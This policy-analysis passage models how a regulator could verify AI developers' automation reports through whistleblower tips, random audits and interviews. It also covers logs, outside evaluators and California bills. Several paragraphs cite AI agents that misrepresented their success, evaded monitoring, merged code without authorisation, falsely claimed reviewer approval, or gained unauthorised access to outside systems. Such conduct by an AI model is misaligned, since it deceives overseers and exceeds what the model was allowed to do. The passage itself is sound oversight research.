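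If an employee warns the company first, the regulator should date their tip from that warning, as the SEC does. A developer that corrects its figure within ten working days of the warning could avoid the daily penalty if it tells the regulator what was wrong and that an employee pointed it out. Employees and developers would then both have a reason to resolve honest errors internally, and the regulator would notice if the same developer kept making errors in the same direction.

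The tip office should store names separately from evidence and let only a few people see both. Beri and Baker recommend cybersecurity measures to protect informants' identities, and developers' secrets need the same protection. The office could log each time a staff member opens a file, and it could delete material unrelated to the reported figure. A leak from the office would be a good reason for developers to resist further demands for documents and for employees to withhold tips.

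## What silence proves and how much auditing is still needed

Even with good rules for handling tips, most automation reports will never draw one. A regulator that relies on whistleblowers therefore has to judge most reports by the absence of a tip. How much evidence that absence provides depends on how many people could have sent a tip and how likely each was to send one.

### The arithmetic of silence

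Let *n* be the number of insiders who know that a report is false, and *s* the chance that any one of them exposes it. If they decide independently, the detection probability is

*Q* = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If each person who knows has a chance *s* of speaking up, the chance that all *n* of them keep quiet is (1 − *s*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one speaks up is *Q* = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. If *s* is 2 percent, *Q* is about 64 percent when 50 people know and about 10 percent when five do.

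Suppose the regulator starts out believing that a fifth of reports are false. Of 1,000 reports, 200 would then be false. With 50 informed insiders behind each one, tips expose about 127 of them and miss 73. The regulator is left with 873 reports that drew no tip, and about 8 percent of those are false. With five insiders, tips expose only 19 false reports, and about 18 percent of the 981 that remain are false. In general, if *f* is the share of reports that are false to begin with, the chance that a report is false after silence is

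*f* × (1 − *Q*) / (*f* × (1 − *Q*) + 1 − *f*)

The same *Q* determines how large a sanction has to be. Deterring a developer that would gain $100 million from a false report takes a sanction of about $157 million if 50 people know the report is false, and $1.04 billion if five do.

These sanctions assume that every true tip succeeds. If only three in five do, the sanctions rise to about $262 million and $1.73 billion. The regulator can still infer just as much from silence, because the absence of a tip is informative whether or not the tip would have held up in court.

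A large sanction also makes silence more believable, because it deters developers from filing false reports. If the threat of a $1.04 billion sanction cut the share of false reports from 20 percent to 5, silence from five insiders would leave a 4.5 percent chance that a report was false. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the sanction, since the silence only lowers the chance from 5 percent to 4.5. But the regulator can't observe the share of false reports directly, so it would be relying on its own estimate of how well the threat works.

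### Colleagues who keep quiet together

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine six ways countries could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. One is whistleblower programmes, which they rate as simple and ready to use but of unclear effectiveness, because the result depends on the same two quantities, "the number and loyalty of accomplices".

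Loyalty tends to be shared across a whole team, and the formula does not account for this. Suppose that in half of all teams nobody would report, and in the other half each person has a 4 percent chance of reporting. The average chance is still 2 percent, but the detection probability with 50 insiders falls from 64 to 44 percent. However large the teams grew, *Q* could never exceed 50 percent, and the regulator's doubt after silence could never fall below 11 percent.

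The table shows how much the result moves with each assumption, starting again from a 20 percent chance that a report is false.

| Insiders who know | Detection probability | Chance the report is false after silence | Sanction that deters a $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, each with a 2 percent chance of exposing it | 64 percent | 8 percent | $157 million |
| 50, but half of all teams never report | 44 percent | 12 percent | $230 million |
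| 50, each with a 1 percent chance | 39 percent | 13 percent | $253 million |
| 20, each with a 2 percent chance | 33 percent | 14 percent | $301 million |
| 5, each with a 2 percent chance | 10 percent | 18 percent | $1.04 billion |

A developer can deliberately move down this table. It can hire people who seem unlikely to report, which lowers *s*, or keep the relevant records to a small group, which lowers *n*. Restricting access is more worrying because a developer can restrict just the figures it means to falsify. If 50 people at a typical developer see how the agent ratio is calculated, the regulator may take silence to mean there is an 8 percent chance that the ratio is false. At the one developer that let only five people see the calculation, the chance is actually 18 percent.

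The regulator could make developers state how many employees had access to both the reported figure and the records behind it. Employees could easily contradict a false count. For example, an engineer who lost access to a dashboard in March would know it, as would any colleagues who lost access the same day.

Silence over several quarters should be more reassuring than silence after one report. If five insiders made a fresh decision every quarter, the chance of exposing a practice that continued for a year would be 33 percent instead of 10 percent. But someone who kept quiet one quarter will probably keep quiet the next for the same reasons, so the real gain is smaller. Staff turnover helps more, because the developer doesn't yet know whether a new analyst would report the practice.

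Silence is also worthless as evidence if staff have never heard of the programme or don't trust it. If a developer's employees regularly send in a few small questions, such as whether waiting time counts or who belongs in the headcount, the office at least knows that they read the rules and are willing to write. If a company with 1,000 research staff has sent nothing, the regulator should question whether the channel works before it takes any reassurance from the company's reports.

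### Automation removes the witnesses

Automating AI research reduces the number of people who could expose a false report about it, which most kinds of fraud do not do. A hospital that bills for unnecessary operations still needs surgeons, nurses and clerks. An AI developer would be reporting the share of work that people no longer do, so whistleblower rewards are weakest as a check when the true share is highest. A developer with a strong reason to understate its automation is also likely to have few people left who know the real number.

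Assume, for illustration, that 50 people would know about a false figure if humans did all the work, and that this number falls in proportion to the share of work done by AI. Assume too that an audit catches a false figure 80 percent of the time. The last column gives the share of reports the regulator would have to audit at random to keep the overall chance of detection at 64 percent.

| Share of the work done by AI | Insiders who know | Detection probability from tips alone | Reports to audit |
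|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 50 | 64 percent | None |
| 60 percent | 20 | 33 percent | 57 percent |
| 80 percent | 10 | 18 percent | 69 percent |
| 90 percent | 5 | 10 percent | 75 percent |

The need for auditing rises early and then levels off. Most of the protection that a large staff provides is gone by the time AI does 60 percent of the work.

Developers may not shrink in this way. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's recent speedup, so the number of possible witnesses there may still be growing. But the witnesses who matter are the people who handle the records behind a reported figure, and their number can fall while the company grows. An agent can already write the script that calculates a ratio, run it every night and draft the paragraph presenting the result.

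Larger awards could make up for some of the loss. But for five people to give the same 64 percent detection probability as 50, each would need an 18 percent chance of reporting, nine times the original chance, and there is no evidence that money alone can do that. A cheaper remedy is to set a minimum number of witnesses by law. For example, a developer might have to give at least 20 employees, in several teams, access to the logs, the script and the filed report. But an engineer with no connection to the reported figure may never open the file, so the rule would work best if those employees also had to use the data in their jobs.

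### Logs and AI agents as witnesses

Agents produce far more detailed logs than humans do, and career worries don't affect what those logs contain. But the logs can't replace the missing people on their own, because somebody has to know that a log exists and decide to search it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard that can be. After discovering that its models might have reached the real internet during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which Anthropic noticed in August while assembling material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Its model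 Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Here the company wanted to find the incidents and had every log it needed, but it overlooked one until it went back to the files at an outside evaluator's request. A developer that would rather not find an incident could leave the relevant logs out of the search. Unread logs are therefore not a check, although logs are excellent evidence once a person has pointed to them.

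A developer's AI agents could have instructions to alert the regulator if they came across a false figure, but their reliability is a problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions of AI agents writing code and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 percent of them and evaded monitoring about as often. In some sessions, agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. An approval recorded in a log may therefore be false even when no human has tampered with it.

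The formula gives 50 people a good chance of exposing a false report because they decide independently, with different temperaments, friendships and savings. Fifty copies of one model have had the same training and will often overlook the same thing, so they may be worth little more than one witness. The developer also writes the copies' instructions and can retrain them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company already has Claude review part of its risk assessment. Such a review may well catch honest mistakes, but the regulator would have a better chance of catching deliberate misreporting by running a model of its own choosing on logs that the developer can't edit.

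### What auditors find, and what they get to see

Outside checks of AI developers vary widely in depth. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mostly on information that Anthropic supplied and added a few tests. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based on a single internal document. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating went much further, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the size of the team. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers. Mowshowitz (2026) examines the terms of these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

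| Check | Main evidence | Effort | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview | 10 business days of access to the model | Could review and edit the text |
| METR on misalignment risk | Anthropic's internal risk report | "Relatively lightweight" | Could veto or redact |
| METR on research acceleration | Internal data, about 15 interviews | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information |
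| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records, talks with researchers | Six people for four months | Can request redactions of confidential information |

Even in the lightweight review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

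An employee might have known about the weak monitoring without having anything to report, since no rule required it to be strong. Auditors can pursue questions of judgement that an award programme has to leave alone. They can also combine records from departments that never talk to each other, which removes the problem of the engineer who sees only half of a ratio. And they catch mistakes that nobody inside has noticed. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, a small error but one that can matter in a small survey.

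Staff know things that an auditor has to ask for. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities partway through the acceleration assessment. METR had not yet reached a conclusion and could only disclose that the check had not gone ahead. Nothing suggests the division was embarrassing, but if it had been, the finance and infrastructure staff would have known and METR would not. Employees also hear instructions, so the analyst can explain who wanted a filter added nine days before a filing, when an auditor can see only that someone added it.

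Sometimes auditors and employees see the same problem. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. Two employees had reportedly warned executives about a similar gap. If they had told a regulator, it could have checked their claim in much less than three weeks.

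The quality of an audit depends heavily on whether the developer can refuse requests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying it had "unprecedented access", which included training metrics, forecasts and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could still turn down individual requests, and METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A regulator with subpoena power would not have to stay on good terms with the developer.

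Access has been improving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and listed expertise and independence among evaluators' needs. Six METR staff now have Anthropic equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require redactions of sensitive findings. Independence is hard to preserve in such a small field. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic's acceleration had been in talks about a role at the company and received an offer, which they declined. METR had a colleague without the conflict review the work.

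Auditors, like whistleblowers, need a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. After 11 weeks, METR still had only a wide range for Anthropic's acceleration. The same team could probably have determined an agent ratio with a fixed definition in a week or two, and been much surer of the answer.

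### California's attempts to verify

California is likely to test these ideas before the federal government does. *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing California's SB 53 by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind the law. Frontier developers have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the means to verify their claims. This is meant to produce evidence for later laws without committing the state to rules that would soon be outdated.

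Trust is more developed than verification in that arrangement. Singer and colleagues consider SB 53 a first step, and conclude that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment and respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. The pool of experts is small. For example, one of the writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of the advisers to OpenAI. An award programme would add some verification without the state having to recruit many of these experts, but only if the law also had larger penalties and clearer figures to verify.

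On 7 December 2026, California lawmakers introduced a package of bills that would go much further. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) lists a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight, safety standards and plans for emergency shutdowns. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, introduced in the state that month, would require monthly, independently verified reports.

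Monthly reporting would let verifiers see a false figure sooner, but it would limit how thoroughly they could check each report. Five developers would file 60 reports a year. An audit as thorough as METR's takes 11 weeks, so the same developer would file two more reports before it was finished. Auditing every report this way would take about 1,650 person-weeks a year, or 36 people working full time. Verifiers would therefore have to recalculate a few well-defined numbers each month and do deeper checks only occasionally.

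A moratorium would also give developers more reason to underreport their automation. If the state could halt a developer's research once its automation passed some level, underreporting might be worth billions of dollars, and the sanctions and detection probabilities in the earlier examples would be far too low to deter it. With a gain of $2 billion and 50 insiders, the sanction would have to exceed $3.1 billion. If a legislature attaches severe consequences to a reported number, it needs to spend more on checking that number and should probably not rely on tips alone.

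### Combining tips, interviews and audits

Baker and colleagues recommend using several verification methods together, so that one can catch what another misses. Three of their six methods depend on hardware: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect evaders to get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress, but think the other three could provide some assurance with little preparation.

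Hardware monitoring would only partly help check reports about automation. A power meter could show that a developer used more computing than it declared, which would help check how it divided that computing, but the meter couldn't show whether a person or an agent chose the experiments. To find that out, a regulator has three practical tools besides waiting for tips.

The cheapest kind of audit starts from a tip. Because the tip identifies the script and the date, an engineer can do in days what would take an outside team weeks. But these audits miss false reports that nobody mentions, and with five insiders, nine out of ten false reports go unmentioned. The audits can also expose the informant, particularly in a small team.

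A few random audits protect against both weaknesses, and they are the only way to find out whether silence is evidence that a report is accurate. If the regulator regularly audits reports that drew no tip and finds them accurate, it has grounds to trust the others. But after six clean audits in a year, it can be 95 percent confident only that no more than 39 percent of the reports that drew no tip are false, even if its audits never miss anything. After 30 clean audits over five years, the limit falls to about 10 percent. Finding one false report among the first six would be informative much sooner, because it would show that either some insiders knew and kept quiet or nobody knew.

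Confidential interviews fall between the two in cost. An employee who would never volunteer a tip may still answer a direct question truthfully, because they can no longer stay silent and would otherwise have to lie to an official. If, after every report, inspectors interview everyone who handled a figure, nobody draws suspicion by being interviewed. The regulator should choose whom to interview and keep the company's lawyers out. Baker and colleagues rate interviews as simple and well precedented, but caution that their value depends on how well the accomplices can lie.

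OpenAI sets the terms of its arrangement with Apollo. Apollo can talk to staff, but it cannot publish information based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI has a sensible reason for this restriction, since an employee may be mistaken and a company doesn't want gossip in a public report. But regulators often begin investigations with unsupported accounts, so a statute should let interviewers pass them to the regulator confidentially.

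Interviews and tips are less independent than they look because they rely on the same people. If a team of five is loyal enough that nobody sends a tip, its members may well agree on what to tell an interviewer too. Audits of records don't have this weakness, which is the best reason to keep some audits even when interviews seem to be going well.

### What $5 million would buy

An example with invented but plausible costs shows how a regulator might divide its money. Suppose it has $5 million a year to check 20 quarterly reports from five developers, under these assumptions:

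- An audit on the scale of METR's takes 27.5 person-weeks. At $10,000 a week that is $275,000, and lawyers and secure facilities bring it to $500,000.
- An audit catches a false figure 80 percent of the time.
- An office that receives and investigates tips costs $2 million a year. Awards come out of sanctions and cost the budget nothing.
- Each insider has a 2 percent chance of exposing a false figure unprompted and a 10 percent chance in a confidential interview.
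- Interviewing up to 12 informed employees about each report costs $50,000 per report, or $1 million a year.

| Spending | Detection probability, 50 insiders | Detection probability, 5 insiders | Sanction that deters a $100 million gain, 5 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random audits | 40 percent | 40 percent | $250 million |
| Tip office only, leaving $3 million unspent | 64 percent | 10 percent | $1.04 billion |
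| Tip office and six random audits | 72 percent | 31 percent | $319 million |
| Tip office, interviews on every report and four random audits | 89 percent | 50 percent | $198 million |

Spending the tip office's $2 million on four audits instead would give a detection probability of only 16 percent, so the tip office is the better purchase when at least nine insiders know about a false figure. If fewer know, the regulator should buy audits first. But a tip office can't use much more money once it is running properly, and the remaining $3 million has to be spent on something else in either case.

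Interviews do best in the table, but that result depends on the least certain assumption, which is how much a direct question raises an insider's chance of disclosure. If it raised the chance only from 2 to 4 percent, interviewing a team of five would do about as much good as the two extra audits the same money could buy. A regulator could begin with a year of interviews at two developers and compare what it learned with the results of its audits.

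The assumption that an audit catches 80 percent of false figures is also optimistic unless the rules define the reported numbers precisely. If audits caught only 40 percent, ten audits would give a detection probability of 20 percent, and the tip office would be better with as few as 12 insiders, even if the whole $5 million went to audits.

Under these assumptions, auditing all 20 reports would cost $10 million a year, or $2 million per developer, which is a small fee for companies with billions of dollars in revenue. The audits would catch 80 percent of false figures, no matter how few people knew about them. The work would require about 12 full-time auditors who can read cluster logs and have no ties to the companies they audit. A regulator that can recruit only three or four such people will have to leave most reports unaudited, whatever its budget.
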